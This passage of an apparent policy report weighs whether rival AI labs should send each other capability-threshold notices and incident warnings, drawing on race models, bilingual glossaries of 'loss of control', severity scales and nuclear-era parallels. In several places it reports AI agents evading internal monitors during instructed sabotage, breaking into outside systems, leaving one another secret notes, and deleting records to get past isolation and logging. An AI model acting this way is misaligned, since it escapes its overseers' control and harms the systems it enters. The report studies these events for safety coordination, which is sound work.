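OpenAI's release-day overview reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. This would help engineers in Hangzhou more than any of the above, because any lab that relies on reading its models' reasoning has cause to check whether its own monitors still work. A lab could send this warning without mentioning a threshold.

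### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

A rival that receives notice might copy the sender or defend itself, but it might also take less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this possibility in *Racing to the Precipice* and concluded that the danger is greater when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team is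 indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success.

In equilibrium, two teams choose safety as follows, with 1 as the upper limit:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose μ/2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead.

Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how close the rival is. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and the stronger one has a capability of 1. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If it learns that its rival is at 0.9, its lead is only 0.1, so it cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If it learns that the rival is at 0.2, its lead of 0.8 lets it raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance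 falls to 20%.

The average effect depends on how often rivals turn out to be close. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in this model, but a frontier lab that tests its models can't remain ignorant of their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were effectively ignorant of their own abilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. For a threshold notice, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Publicity makes no difference to the risk in the first row and raises it in the second and third. It lowers the risk in the fourth, where enmity is moderate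 and a team gains more by cutting corners, so their summary that information increases danger is too strong.

### When luck decides the winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, two states compete, and a parameter called decisiveness, m, determines how reliably the better performer wins. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. Low values suit early research, when a weaker team can get lucky, while high values suit a late stage, when everybody knows what to do and the faster team finishes first.

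In an example with high enmity (0.9) and μ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher. When luck matters, cutting corners barely improves a state's chance of winning, so two states that know they are level have little reason to do it. A weak state that can see how far behind it is will also stop taking risks, whereas one that knows only that it is weak may take them in the hope that its rival is weak too. When races are decisive, a tiny sacrifice of safety can change the winner, so states that know they are level sacrifice a lot.

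The difference isn't always large. As m grows without limit, the model reduces to Armstrong and colleagues' version, whose formulas put the risk in this example at about 49% with either kind of information.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's safety affect the chance of disaster too, that chance rose in all three information cases, because each state suffers more from the other's carelessness and gains less from its own care. Rival AI labs are closer to this version, since a lab in second place still trains and runs dangerous models.

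A threshold notice also gives much less detail than the public information in either model. The Hangzhou lab learns only that San Francisco's system is above a threshold. If its own system is just below the threshold, it may conclude that the race is close, and if its system is far below, it learns that it is far behind. San Francisco learns nothing about Hangzhou. Both models treat capability as fixed, so they omit the help a rival gets from learning that a capability is possible, and any defences that a notice would prompt. The models show that a notice could make a rival less careful, but not how likely that is.

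### Where are the United States and China in these models?

American and Chinese decision-makers may disagree about how decisive the race is. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers see a "winner-takes-all race". His colleague Scott Kennedy said the Chinese believe in "multiple races", in manufacturing, robotics and other uses of AI. In the model's terms, Washington believes that decisiveness and enmity are both high, the combination that makes publicity dangerous, while Beijing sees less to gain by cutting corners.

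If both are right, a notice that a Chinese lab had caught up would be more dangerous than a notice that an American lab had pulled ahead. American executives who thought the first lab would win the prize would learn that they had lost their lead. Chinese engineers would learn from the reverse notice that they were still behind, which most of them already believe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related paper on risky technology races, supports part of this. In its model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use the risky technology until it has caught up.

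The historical evidence is thinner than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Soviet launch of Sputnik as a case where public proof that a race was close made the other side speed up. President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite program a higher priority, and the first American satellite followed four months later. As an example of private information, they cite the race to build long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. In 1961, the Americans learned that the Soviets had only 4, compared with 40 of their own.

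Sputnik and Khrushchev's boast both date from October 1957. American leaders were reacting to both at once, so it is hard to attribute one response to public information and the other to private information. But the missile case illustrates a problem with threshold notices. A lab could exaggerate to discourage its rival, and the rival might speed up in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information about Soviet missiles might have prevented the build-up. A rival can check a threshold notice only by testing the model after its release, so a lab would need a record of accurate notices to be believed before then.

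### What each side assumes about the other's precautions

Sheehan appears to disagree with Armstrong and colleagues. He argues that without any information about testing or guardrails, American and Chinese leaders will assume that the other side has given up on safety in a reckless race. He wants a dialogue to correct that assumption.

His claim is about safety practices and both models are about capabilities, so both can be true. In the earlier example, the leading team has a capability of 1 and its rival has 0.9. If the leader believes that the rival takes no precautions, the rival's score is 0.9, and the leader has to keep its own safety below 0.1 to stay in front. If the leader learns that the rival's safety is actually 0.4, the rival's score is 0.5, and the leader can raise its safety to almost 0.5 and still win. This outcome isn't stable, because the rival might then cut its precautions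 to overtake. But it shows that information about precautions can lower the pressure to cut safety in the same case where information about capabilities raises it.

Fear of an imaginary competitor has had large effects before. Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take atomic research seriously, but later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he "known that the Germans would not succeed" (quoted in Emery-Xu and colleagues' 2023 manuscript). His regret was about capability, so it supports disclosure by a side that is far behind, which Sheehan's argument does not require.

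A threshold notice can include both the level reached and the company's response. OpenAI's August post gave the level and listed what the company was doing about it, including pauses, isolated test environments and monitoring. A private notice could do the same by adding one clause: "We have stopped internal use until the new safeguards are in place." From this, the rival learns that reaching a threshold slows the sender down. It also learns that it has a small opportunity to catch up. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which is about 7% of a seven-month lag.

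The rival can't verify the clause, and a lab would have an obvious motive to invent it. Sheehan doesn't expect either side to take such statements on trust, but he thinks people can tell in conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. One sentence in a notice gives the rival far less to judge this by than a dialogue would.

### How did China react to Mythos and Astra?

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April and OpenAI's posts about Astra were in effect threshold notices, although they were public. Geopolitechs reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos to its own researchers, a handful of partners and vetted security specialists, and that most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired. Chinese readers learned that an American company had a powerful tool for cyberattacks that they could not use.

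Chinese officials turned to defence, and they also became more willing to talk. Chan writes that the head of China's main security agency issued a rare public warning that critical infrastructure was now vulnerable to AI-led attacks, referring to recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. At the Geneva talks two years earlier, Chinese officials had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical.

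The labs' reactions are harder to judge. Chan says Chinese AI companies are trying to move faster to narrow the gap with American models, but he describes this as their general strategy and does not attribute it to Mythos. Remler said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some had said they might never catch up. The race models predict despair in a competitor that discovers it is far behind, and this should make a dangerous sprint less likely. But the report of despair is one former American official's impression, and a discouraged lab could still work harder.

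According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers saw a motive in the American alarm, believing that the United States seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". A notice that asked the receiver to slow down would invite that suspicion more than one that reported only the capability level.

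Astra is a poorer test. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest functions much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos, so Chinese readers received a similar message for the second time in five months. By then they had also seen OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, which Chinese state media covered widely, and an American security company had built an experimental tool that could quickly take over accounts on the messaging platform WeChat. Xi had already mentioned loss of control in July. When a senior official at China's internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control", he cited the American breakouts. Chinese officials visibly reacted to what American agents had done, but a reaction to Astra's level of capability is much harder to find.

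## What does shared terminology add?

The Chinese regulator who warned of "extreme loss of control" cited break-outs that his listeners had already read about, so they could tell what he meant. A private warning between labs may be three sentences long and describe an event that nobody else has heard of. If the engineers in Hangzhou aren't sure what "loss of control" means, they can ask whether the agent left the network or merely disobeyed an instruction. But they would be asking the San Francisco lab for details it chose to leave out, and even a refusal to answer would reveal something. Labs can avoid this question by agreeing on the term's meaning in advance, when neither has an incident to hide.

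### 失控 and "loss of control"

The closest thing to a bilingual reference comes from the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), American experts define loss of control as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Possible causes include deception, self-replication and misalignment (a mismatch between a system's goals and what people intended).

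The Chinese term is 失控 (shīkòng). Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI, even though preventing 失控 is a principle of version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. China Daily quotes a Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher who called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". Li Qiang, the military-law scholar who wrote the Tsinghua entry, proposed that an AI system is in 失控 if it fails to run according to the goals people intended, or if people can't effectively supervise it and intervene.

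The "or" makes the Chinese definition much wider. The entry also lists a use from Framework 2.0 in which weapons knowledge is what gets out of control: extremists learn from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and existing controls fail. Americans would usually call this misuse, since the model may have done exactly what its user asked. Read literally, the definitions sort events like this:

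| Event | American experts' "loss of control" | Chinese experts' 失控 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent disobeys, and an engineer switches it off | No | Yes |
| An agent copies itself to outside servers, and nobody can stop it | Yes | Yes |
| An extremist gets weapons advice from an obedient model | No | Yes, as the framework uses the word |

Suppose the two labs have promised to warn each other of any loss of control. The San Francisco agent used a stray password and deleted a record, but engineers could still shut it down. The San Francisco lab's lawyers decide that the event doesn't qualify under the American definition, so they send no warning. The Hangzhou lab, going by its own definition, takes the silence to mean that no San Francisco agent has disobeyed.

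The same gap can produce a false alert. The Hangzhou lab uses 失控 to report that extremists got weapons advice from its open-weight model, and a translator writes "loss of control". Engineers in San Francisco suspend their agents and spend a week checking whether any have escaped. They find nothing, so they trust the next warning less, and they never check whether their own model gives the same weapons advice.

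Translation can introduce further errors. The English half of the Tsinghua entry describes what extremists might do "without insufficient management", where the Chinese means "without effective control". A reader can work out the intended meaning from the rest of the paragraph, but a three-sentence warning provides much less context.

Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and helps to organise or plan its operations, and "effective control" of particular acts only if it ordered them. By analogy, OpenAI probably had overall control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it lacked effective control of the break-in because nobody ordered it. If loss of control meant the absence of effective control, every unrequested act would count, and labs would have far too much to report.

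### "Incident", "critical" and "super intelligence"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has published definitions that many governments could use. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be an injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

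Under this definition, the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May were at most a hazard. A chatbot that infringed somebody's copyright would be an incident, because the list of rights includes intellectual property. A lab that promised to report every "incident" could therefore have to tell its rival about a copyright infringement but not about agents that were secretly communicating. The IAPS definition covers only events that require an urgent, large-scale response, so it would normally exclude both.

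"Critical" is easier to clarify. OpenAI uses it for a defined level of ability, while the OECD uses it to describe infrastructure. A Chinese translator might choose 关键 (key), 严重 (serious) or 临界 (at a tipping point), and none of these would lead a reader to OpenAI's definition. The sender can avoid this by writing "Critical, as OpenAI's safety framework defines it", because that definition is public.

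The US government's threshold is harder to share. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of cyber ability to determine which systems are "covered frontier models". Asia Society attributes the secrecy to concern that publishing the threshold could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations. An American lab could tell a lab in Hangzhou that its model was "covered" but couldn't explain what that meant.

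The two governments used different names for their dialogue. In September 2026, the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said in its fact sheet that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than artificial intelligence, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", EconoTimes reported.

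This mismatch probably did no harm, since each side knew what the other was talking about. But "superintelligence" ordinarily means a system far more capable than any human at almost everything, and a channel for "SI incidents" in that sense might not cover any of the 2026 break-ins. On the administration's reading, it would cover every break-in that was serious enough, but EconoTimes found in mid-November that public materials still did not explain what qualified as a reportable incident.

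### One glossary or two?

According to Brookings (2025), the lack of shared definitions soon hindered the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. In Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including autonomy and lethality, and the first American glossary followed in August. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk a year after the first Munich session, and that each side defined nine of them. Tsinghua published its entry on 失控 (loss of control) in January 2026.

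The teams produced two glossaries, one American and one Chinese, though China Daily described the result as a "shared glossary". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams chose to compare meanings instead of looking for a lowest common denominator. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the work was about "understanding why we define things differently".

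Two glossaries are enough for labs to understand each other's messages. If the San Francisco engineers know that 失控 can refer to weapons knowledge, they will consider that possibility before they suspend their agents, and neither side has to change its usage. But if the labs promise to send messages, they need to agree on a definition of the event that triggers one. Labs that warn each other voluntarily can negotiate that definition later. They can also avoid most disputed words by describing behaviour, as in "An agent used a password nobody had given it", which is clear in either language.

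Even allies have to keep updating a shared glossary. When American and European officials revised theirs, they added 13 terms and amended 24, according to the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*.

### Putting a number on an event

A severity scale compresses a judgement into one number or word. The best-known example is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990 to help officials tell the public how serious an event was. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl was a 7, and Three Mile Island was a 5. Someone who knows the scale can understand "level 5" in any language without knowing anything about the reactor's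 design.

The OECD framework has five terms for severity: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. People can more easily disagree about how to apply these. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. One careful official might call this a hazard because nobody was hurt, while another might call it an incident because the model had broken into a government system.

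A scale can have exact numbers and still not be useful. The Brookings glossary defines a catastrophic risk partly as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population. That is about 68 million people in the United States and 280 million in China. An accident that permanently harmed 100 million people would therefore meet this part of the definition in the United States but not in China.

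A scale based on harm also ranks signs of loss of control lowest, although labs most need to hear about these. INES partly avoids this by counting failed safeguards. A fire at the Vandellòs nuclear plant in Spain in 1989 released no radiation, but it was rated 3 because it disabled safety systems. AI labs could count failed safeguards too. The San Francisco agent got past the network's isolation, the password controls and the main activity log, but not the backup record. Its lab could report that three of four safeguards failed, which would show Hangzhou that the event was serious without naming any of the safeguards.

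Early ratings can be badly wrong. Japanese regulators rated the Fukushima accident at 5 one week after it began, then raised it to 7 about three weeks later. A rating can help a recipient decide how quickly to read a warning, but it can't replace the warning, because an engineer can't learn from it which log to check. There may be some Chinese interest in a scale, since Sun Chenghao's essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) proposes that China and the U.S. promote common ways of sorting AI risks into tiers.

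### A form to fill in

A reporting template specifies which facts to include in a message, so senders don't forget any and readers know where to find them. Proposed AI reporting systems vary a lot, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that some have conflicting designs and goals. For the OECD template, Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible questions from four existing systems and kept 29, of which only seven are mandatory. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the systems, and the other 19 filled gaps.

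The template fits the five-field warning only in part:

| Field in the warning | Nearest OECD question | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| What was seen | Description of the incident | Yes |
| Setting | The system's task and level of autonomy | No |
| Severity | Severity | Yes |
| Containment | Actions taken | No |
| What to check | None | – |

The OECD wrote its template mainly to help policymakers understand harms and identify risky systems. An engineer looking for the same fault needs the last row of the table, which the template lacks. The template also requires information that a lab might not want to give a rival, including who is reporting and supporting material. An optional question asks for steps to reproduce the incident, which could amount to instructions if the incident was a break-in.

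Its answer format is more useful. Many questions offer a fixed list of answers, such as that the AI system was a direct cause, was a contributing factor or failed to act. The labs can translate these lists in advance, so nobody has to translate an answer under pressure. Rival labs could keep the tick-boxes, drop most of the questions and add one line about what to check.

### Do definitions prevent anything by themselves?

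Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols as low in security risk. They see a common definition of an "AI incident" as a foundation for domestic monitoring systems that can work together. The parties would still need to specify what information to share and with whom.

The value of a definition depends on how often somebody uses it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the receiver misunderstands one warning in five, which reduces the value of the short warning from 3% of L to 2.4%. A glossary that prevented every misunderstanding would restore 0.6% of L, or $60 million if L is $10 billion. The gain recurs with each warning of that kind and is zero if the labs never send one.

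Shared definitions have some use even without a private channel. Labs already read each other's public posts, and Anthropic found incidents of its own after reading one. A Chinese engineer who reads "Critical" in an American post, or an American who reads 失控 in a Chinese framework, would benefit from a glossary today.

### The nuclear powers' glossary

The P5 are the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to write a glossary of nuclear terms at a 2009 conference in London. In a later statement, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, they set up a working group with the stated aim of making their consultations more efficient. China led the work. The first edition appeared in 2015, and China submitted the second on behalf of all five in a P5 (2021)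 working paper.

For *Overcoming disunity*, Hoell and Persbo (2020) interviewed more than 60 officials and experts about the P5's work. Some states without nuclear weapons were disappointed that the glossary's first edition borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries and left out vocabulary about disarmament. One critic feared that people would see the glossary as a distraction from "real" disarmament, and another called it "adding insult to injury". Officials from the five states replied that the idea came from treaty negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union, where each side had sometimes understood the same term differently. They also argued that borrowing was useful because all five governments had now accepted the definitions.

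The glossary survived a deterioration in relations. The P5 held no formal conferences in 2017 and 2018, but glossary meetings resumed in Beijing in 2019. At a later conference, the five agreed about the glossary while still distrusting one another's plans to modernise their weapons, according to the European Leadership Network. It is harder to find anything that the glossary led to. The treaty's 2015 review conference, where the five presented the first edition, ended without an agreed document. The 2026 conference also ended without one, after its president had drafted four versions, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years*. No glossary could have settled the disputes behind those failures, so the failures are weak evidence that this one was worthless.

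American and Soviet negotiators needed definitions to write treaties. The P5 had no treaty to write, so critics could easily call its glossary a substitute for action. Labs would be less open to that criticism if they defined a handful of words for warnings they were about to send. They could also borrow existing definitions freely, as the P5 did. The P5 took six years to produce a first edition, which would be far too slow for labs, but labs need perhaps five terms, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams worked through nine in about a month.

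### Can a government bend the definitions?

Governments do sometimes write standards for their own benefit. A World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. Bucknall and colleagues argue that Chinese actors pushed through a set of telecommunications standards largely by themselves, then used this rule to justify imposing them on foreign companies in China. They add that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

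Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, worries that an agreement between the US and China would mean little if they defined its vaguer terms differently. In July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American might have taken this to mean protecting users, but Kimmel points out that it can also mean protecting a country's own technology industry and guarding against foreign threats. The Chinese word 安全 adds to the ambiguity because it covers both "safety" and "security".

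Chinese scholars have the same suspicion of American terms. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS argues that talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes American companies look like essential partners in controlling them. It treats AI risk assessment as "strategic gamesmanship", since nobody can prove which risk is greatest.

Labs would probably bend definitions for pettier reasons. A lab might want "unauthorised access" to cover only cases with damage, so that its own near misses didn't count. An American lab might want "misuse" to include distillation, so that Chinese competitors would have to report themselves. Terms for things an engineer can observe are harder to bend in this way. People can argue indefinitely about whether a system is "controllable", but they can usually check the logs to see whether an agent used an account that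 its operator had not approved.

A lab also has little to gain from skewing a definition in its favor if the definition creates no duties. When warnings are voluntary, a lab that dislikes a definition can describe the event in its own words. Labs would have more reason to skew definitions if governments based rules for incident reporting or market entry on the labs' glossary. A glossary with legal force would probably also meet resistance in Washington, where Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance".

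## What have narrow exchanges between rivals achieved in other fields?

The P5 agreed on definitions while distrusting one another's weapons. Other rivals have exchanged more than definitions. The United States told the Soviet Union how to lock its nuclear weapons, nuclear operators in rival countries inspect one another's power stations, and competing firms tell one another about cyberattacks. These cases differ in what the parties shared, what they withheld, whether anyone used what was shared, and whether it prevented harm. Evidence of prevented harm is the scarcest because accidents that don't happen aren't recorded.

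### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops people from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans or started a war. Bucknall and colleagues point out that early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

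*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that rivals need more trust to share complex safety technologies than simple ones. An expert can pass on a simple technology by describing its principle, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by working together and can't fully write down. To share those skills, experts from the two sides have to work on each other's problems, and each side may learn things about the other's weapons that it was not supposed to know. They will take that risk only if earlier contact has given them some trust in each other.

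The Soviets needed only the principle, because a competent weapons engineer who is told to fit a lock that needs a code from headquarters knows what to build and can build it from his own parts. Similarly, the engineers in Hangzhou can use their own tools to follow the instruction to compare an agent's logs with an independent record.

It is less clear how quickly the Soviet Union used the idea. Ding reports that it had adopted such locks by the end of the 1960s. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the weapons the Soviet military took charge of from 1958 had no comparable devices, which came "much later". He gives no date, so the two accounts may be compatible. Adoption was also uneven. Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet nuclear expert, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the country's 15,000 smaller battlefield weapons had fewer mechanical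 and electronic locks than its strategic ones. The battlefield weapons were also the easiest to move, and therefore to steal.

Nobody knows how many accidents the locks prevented. The Soviet Union had other safeguards from the start. According to Podvig, special units stored most warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, and there is no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. Missile crews took custody of armed missiles only in the second half of the 1960s, when the country began putting them in silos. Locks would have become more useful then. But Soviet designers were already worried about unauthorised launches, and aimed to make one about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Engineers with that aim might well have thought of a coded lock on their own, so n in the benefit formula may have been low.

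The evidence is thin too. Podvig found virtually no documents about Soviet nuclear accidents, and most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The American decision still looks sound, because it posed almost no risk to American security and even a small reduction in the risk of nuclear war was worth having. But the case is poor evidence of how much such a low-risk message achieves.

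### Why Pakistan didn't get the locks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration considered giving Pakistan PAL technology but decided against it, according to a New York Times report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). The newspaper reported that the United States had earlier helped France and Russia with delicate points of nuclear security, but it attributed the decision on Pakistan to legal restrictions. It added that Pakistani officials suspected American locks might contain a secret switch for disabling their weapons.

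The United States also spent almost $100 million over six years on a classified programme to help secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but American officials debated whether Pakistan's reluctance to reveal details of its arsenal had made the programme less effective (Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) summarises the newspaper report). Pakistan's Foreign Office called the report distorted. It described the contacts as an effort to learn from other countries' best practices and insisted that Pakistan had always had clear "red lines" (Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted*, 2007).

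RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives another American motive for not sharing, the fear that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. It also emphasises that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered sharing with both Pakistan and China, even though circumstances otherwise favoured it. This fits Ding's argument. By the 2000s, American locks were far more complex than in the early 1960s, and fitting one to a foreign warhead would have required knowledge of that warhead.

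Pakistan's suspicion suggests that a rival's idea is easier to accept than a rival's device. If the San Francisco lab offered the Hangzhou lab its log-monitoring software instead of a sentence about logs, engineers in Hangzhou would have to search the code for a backdoor, and might refuse to install it even if they found none.

### Power companies that inspect one another

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a closer parallel to contact between labs, because its members are the companies and organisations that run nuclear power stations. They founded it in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, and it has regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, as Nuclear Engineering International notes. It brought American and Soviet operators together before the Cold War ended.

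Chernobyl gave nuclear operators a reason to share warnings about faults. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods to shut down a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly raise its power. INSAG-7, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1992 review of the accident, found that the designers had informed other plants, but nobody corrected the flaw in time. The warning came from within the operators' own country and industry, but they failed to act because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

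WANO's main method is the peer review. When a plant asks for one, a team of experts from other members visits, compares the plant's work with the industry's best practice, and reports its strengths and weaknesses. Reviews can also cover a whole company, according to WANO's *Peer review*. Plants traditionally had a visit every four years. Members now also send WANO data every quarter on about 60 indicators, such as whether maintenance backlogs are growing, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. A plant can therefore get feedback every quarter between visits.

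Members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) share far more with one another than with the public. WANO keeps its work strictly confidential, so a plant manager can admit a weakness to visiting reviewers without it becoming public. Labs would probably need similar protection before they described near misses to one another. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviews work.

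The members clearly use the system. They have completed more than 1,000 reviews in about 35 years, and more than 400 reactor units take part in the quarterly monitoring. It is harder to establish whether they have fewer accidents as a result, because serious accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of the years before and after 1989, and regulation, training and equipment changed over the same period. The claims of success come mostly from WANO. The Fukushima accident of 2011 happened at a member's plant. WANO saw a need to do more and afterwards expanded and intensified its reviews, though the accident doesn't prove that they are useless.

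WANO's quarterly indicators are its most interesting product for AI labs. Its staff analysed decades of review reports, with some help from machine learning, to find the signs that tend to come before serious problems. No single operator has had enough accidents to find these signs alone. Pooled warnings about AI agents might eventually show which minor anomalies come before a break-in, but labs would need many more cases than the handful they disclosed in 2026.

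Nuclear operators also have stronger reasons to help one another than AI labs do. A power station in Russia doesn't take customers from one in Georgia, so an operator who helps a foreign plant loses no business. But an accident abroad can do it great harm. After Fukushima, Germany permanently closed eight of its own reactors. In the benefit formula, L is large for every operator, while describing a maintenance problem poses little security risk. If a catastrophe at a Chinese lab led governments to shut down American models too, L would be similarly large for American labs, but they would still be competing for customers.

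### Notices between governments

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) helps operators find faults before they cause an accident. Governments have separate agreements for telling each other about events that could cause harm abroad or look like an attack.

| Agreement | When a party must send a message | What it must tell | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | An accidental or unexplained event involving a nuclear weapon could create a risk of war, or a planned missile launch will go beyond its territory towards the other country | What has happened or is about to happen | How the weapon works |
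| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its likely cause and the details of the release | Near misses and accidents with no effect abroad |
| US-Soviet missile-launch agreement, 1988 | It plans to launch a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine | Date, launch area and impact area, at least 24 hours ahead | The purpose of the test and the missile's performance |

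Governments adopted the 1986 convention five months after the Chernobyl accident, in response to Soviet silence. The reactor exploded on 26 April, but Moscow announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The convention's main duty resembles a spillover warning because it applies when damage may reach another country.

Violations of the convention are easier to detect than violations of an AI agreement would be. Radiation spreads, and neighbouring countries can measure it themselves, so a government that hides a large release is likely to be caught within days. An AI agent that enters a foreign system may leave no trace, or may delete the trace it leaves, so a government that suppressed the news would be much more likely to get away with it.

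The 1988 agreement has lasted best. When Russia suspended its participation in New START, the main remaining treaty on strategic weapons, in February 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices. These notices reveal very little, because American satellites would see the launch anyway. They also help the sender by making its test less likely to look like an attack. Few messages between rival labs would be as easy to send. A threshold notice shortly before a public release comes closest, because the rival would soon learn the news.

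Rivals have a worse record of notifying each other about embarrassing failures. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The 1971 agreement was meant for this sort of event, since it also covered the detection of unidentified objects by missile-warning systems if this could create a risk of war. But the alarm was over quickly, and the Soviet Union kept it secret. Telling Washington would have revealed that Soviet satellites could mistake something harmless for an attack. The San Francisco lab would be similarly tempted to stay silent once its engineers had caught the agent and repaired the fault.

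A notice can also fail because the country that receives it doesn't pass it to the people who need it. In January 1995, a scientific rocket launched from Norway set off an alert in Russia, one of the two best-known false alarms that Podvig discusses. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but by most accounts nobody had passed the notice to the radar crew. Norway was not a party to the 1988 agreement, but the same failure could have happened under it.

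### Telephones that nobody answered

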